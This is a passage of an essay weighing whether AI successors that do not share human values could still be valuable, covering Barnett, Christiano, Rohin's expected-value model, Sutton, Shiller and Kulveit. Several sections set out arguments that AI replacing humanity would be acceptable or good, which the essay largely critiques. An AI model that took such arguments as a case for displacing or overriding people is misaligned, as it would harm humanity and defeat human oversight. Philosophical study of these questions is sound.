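In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) doubts that alignment makes much difference by *total utilitarian* standards. A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it, and so has no reason to favour human preferences as such. Alignment would clearly help if it made future beings more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings, but Barnett thinks the case for either is weak.

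He first argues that successors with other values could be conscious. Many people think humans and octopuses are both conscious, though their last common ancestor was a very primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. If they are right, consciousness probably evolved more than once and isn't a rare accident. Leading theories also tend to explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way. Aligned and unaligned systems will have similar pretraining on human text, so there is no obvious reason why only one kind would be conscious. Even strange aims don't rule out a valuable life, since a machine might enjoy making paperclips the way a person enjoys owning a luxury watch.

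The other possibility is that aligned systems will create more conscious beings because people want more of them. Barnett finds this more plausible but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians, and most of the conscious animals people breed are for food. People also want to keep nature wild, whereas a total utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy minds. He expects people with aligned AI mainly to raise their own consumption. Whether the machines serving them are conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious machines are cheaper to run, and that should be much the same for machines that serve other aims. He concludes that alignment is plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian.

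Christiano had already questioned this kind of sympathy for AI systems. He thinks people who expect to be happy for their AI descendants are picturing children who spread through the universe and make some strange new art. He considers it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo expanding through space to maximise profit, or some leftover version of profit that no longer serves any purpose. He says neither comparison is remotely accurate. But the corporation is a useful warning that a successor could come from people, know all about them and still do nothing worthwhile with the galaxies.

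Barnett answers that the PepsiCo machines might be conscious. Ryan, a commenter on his post, replies that nearly all the value in the future will come from those who deliberately try to create it. Suppose 1 per cent of all computing power goes to running the best lives anyone can design, and the other 99 per cent does ordinary work that produces a little happiness by accident. If the designed lives yield a thousand times as much value per unit of computing power, they account for about 91 per cent of the total. The question is then whether people or unaligned systems are more likely to supply that 1 per cent.

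Ryan thinks some people will reflect for a long time and come to care about doing good on a vast scale. They may be able to buy computing power cheaply from everyone else, who will want things like the best land on Earth instead. He also expects people who reflect carefully to end up closer to his own views than AI systems would. Even two successors that want good experiences may disagree about which are best, and one could then get a hundred times less value, by the other's standard, from the same computer.

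Barnett objects that selfish happiness counts as much as happiness somebody creates out of kindness. Ryan answers that there are only about 10 billion people, too few to fill the galaxies with their own enjoyment. But this can also count against alignment, because a small number of very rich humans might produce less total well-being than an enormous population of poorer AI systems.

*Paperclips Can't Fight Back* gives another reason to expect a future with minds in it. It argues that many different ultimate goals would lead a capable successor to spread intelligence through the universe while preserving individuality. But those minds might not be happy. One of Christiano's readers points out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so a successor indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain if this made them more efficient. For a total utilitarian, such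 a future could be much worse than an empty one.

### A million sets of values

Another commenter on Barnett's post, Rohin, offered a simple model. Suppose a million sets of values are consistent with human moral ideas, and one of them is his own. Humanity holds a random selection of them, which we know includes his. If there are 1,000 in the selection and an aligned AI gives them equal weight, Rohin's values get a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI makes a fresh random selection of *S* sets of values. His are among them with probability *S*/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/*S*. Their expected weight is

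(*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000

whatever *S* is. By his standard, the aligned AI does a thousand times better. The same holds for utilitarianism, or for any other values that we know some people hold now.

In reply, Barnett in effect applied the proves-too-much test. He argued that the next generation of humans will also have values we can't predict, so Rohin should be almost as worried about them. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed 500 years ago and might not last another 500. Rohin accepted that a future generation that glorified war and slavery would be very bad. But he shares more background with future humans than with AI systems, so he expects to share more of the humans' values.

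We can add this to the model by supposing that a successor inherits humanity's whole selection with probability ρ and otherwise makes a fresh one. The expected weight on Rohin's values is then

ρ/1,000 + (1 − ρ)/1,000,000

If ρ is 0.9 for grandchildren and 0.3 for an AI system trained on human text, the grandchildren do about three times as well as the AI system, rather than a thousand times as well. These figures are invented, but they show that the model's alarming result depends on assuming that an unaligned system inherits nothing.

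Barnett also thinks utilitarianism is a simple idea that many kinds of minds would discover, as many civilisations might discover pyramids. Rohin doubts this. He thinks people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, all of which an AI system may lack. The system doesn't receive its training score as something it could feel, whereas evolution had to fit learning and thinking into the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have solved that problem. Rohin gives something like this explanation a 20 per cent chance of being right.

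Late in the exchange, it became clear that Barnett and Rohin had different successors in mind. Barnett used "unaligned" to mean a system that developers had trained to behave in a human-like way but that didn't fully share anyone's preferences, like an employee who doesn't want exactly what the company wants. Rohin thought that building such a system might count as pretty successful alignment. Rohin's model fits a successor that starts afresh, while Barnett's comparison with employees fits one that mostly doesn't. Neither had shown which kind developers would produce.

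### Those who welcome replacement

Some writers want machines to replace us, or at least don't mind if they do. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) names the roboticist Hans Moravec as one source of the dream that technology will free the mind from the body. In *Mind Children* (1988) and later books, Moravec describes intelligent machines as our offspring. He thinks we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

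The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. His reasons were that nobody governs the whole world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power. He added that we can choose whether to be proud of our successors as offspring or horrified by them as strangers. Even if every step is right, this is a prediction about who will have power, and it would be just as true of successors that made everyone miserable. Choosing to feel proud of our successors can't make them good either, since we could feel proud of successors that maximised suffering.

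The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that replacement would be good. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), he starts from the principle that we have a strong reason to give later generations a much better world if the sacrifice to us is comparatively small. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial beings with any physical and mental traits we choose. We could then give them better lives than human beings can have, so he concludes that we should arrange our own extinction and leave them the planet's resources.

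Shiller's argument applies only if makers can choose their successors' traits, so it doesn't support handing over to whatever AI we happen to build. Anyone who could choose those traits reliably would have solved much of the alignment problem. It is also unclear why people with that much control would have to die out, given how many other planets there are. And the loss is small only if we give little weight to people's wish for humanity to continue.

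Someone who favours replacement may not want to maximise a simple quantity, such as complexity or intelligence, though critics often assume they do. In the discussion of *Alignment and succession*, one commenter agrees that we should distrust any calculation that recommends a uniform cloud of gas, but says somebody might just want to replace every human with a copy of a particular AI model they admire. The commenter compares humanity to a forest, and would gladly replace many poorer forests with a splendid new one, but not every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. Replacing all of humanity with copies of one model would destroy a great deal of variety.

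### Attachment, consent and doubt

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) discusses why such views spread. AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and a person can relieve the pain by deciding that replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit therefore expects cultural evolution to produce versions of the idea that spread well. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the idea is false. As a reader objected, someone may also hold a belief because they reached it by reliable reasoning. Comforting beliefs deserve an extra check, but we still have to examine the reasons for them.

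One reason to reject replacement is attachment to the human species. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for favouring humans over digital minds. Barnett makes a similar complaint about people who want to preserve the human species for its own sake. He agrees that it would be terrible if everyone alive died, but doesn't think it would be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades, as they will without a cure for ageing.

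That comparison leaves out what people hope will outlast them. A woman who has spent 30 years on a dictionary of her language accepts that she will die before it is finished, because her students will carry on. If everyone dies at once, or the last speakers have no successors who care about the language, most of what she worked for is lost. She can mind this without thinking that humans matter more than other beings. A journalist who covers AI makes the general point that value is always value to someone, and we are valuable to us. This gives people a reason to resist replacement, but it can't show that the replacement is worse from an impartial point of view.

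Consent is a separate objection. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity would mainly have to use force or trickery. A defender might answer that no generation asks its grandparents' permission to take over. But grandchildren don't remove their grandparents to take over, and most grandparents wanted them to be born. If nearly everyone freely chose to have artificial children instead of human ones, this objection would be much weaker, though those children might still abandon projects their predecessors cared about, such as the dictionary.

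The last objection is that the successors might not be conscious. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they are, and that their lives would then contain ten times as much well-being as ours. Their expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2 times that of a human future. A total utilitarian might accept the gamble, but there is an 80 per cent chance that it would leave nobody to enjoy anything. Kulveit argues that we understand consciousness, meaning and value poorly, and that replacing humanity now could permanently destroy things we don't yet understand. This is a strong reason to wait until we know more. If we learned that the successors would be conscious and happy, this objection would no longer apply.

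### What each view asks of a successor

A person may hold several of these views at once. For example, someone who cares about total well-being and about her own family will want a successor that satisfies both concerns.

| View | Shared aims | Shared ways of reflecting | Consciousness | Continuity with existing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility of value | Yes, in every essential part | Yes, or the aims may change | Yes | Not required |
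| Christiano's good successor | Not required | Probably, at least a commitment to something like the golden rule | Left open | Not required |
| We could imagine wanting what it wants | Not required in detail | Yes | Only if it is essential to us | Not required |
| Total utilitarianism about happiness | Only as far as needed to produce happy lives | Not required | Yes, in those who live the lives | Not required |
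| Total utilitarianism about satisfied preferences | Not required | Not required | Perhaps not | Not required |
| Shiller's replacement | Not required | Not required | Yes, if a good life needs it | Not required |
| Preserving the human species | Enough to keep humanity going | Not required | Not required | The species must survive |
| Caring about people alive now | Enough to protect and help them | Not required | Not required | The same individuals must survive |
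| Attachment to human projects | Enough to carry the projects on | Helpful | Depends on the project | Somebody must take over from us |
| Consent | Not required | Not required | Not required | Existing people must agree |
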